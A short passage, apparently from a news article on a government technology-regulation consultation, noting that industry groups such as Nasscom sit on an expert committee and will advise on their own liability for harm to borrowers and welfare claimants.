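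The membership of those bodies may affect the outcome. One of them, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, includes representatives of Nasscom, the Data Security Council and a hardware manufacturers' association. The government also expects industry to do much of the implementation and take primary responsibility for dealing with harm to users. Companies have to be involved because they know their systems best, but they will also be advising on how much they should pay when those systems fail. Borrowers and welfare claimants will have their first formal opportunity to reply during the consultation.
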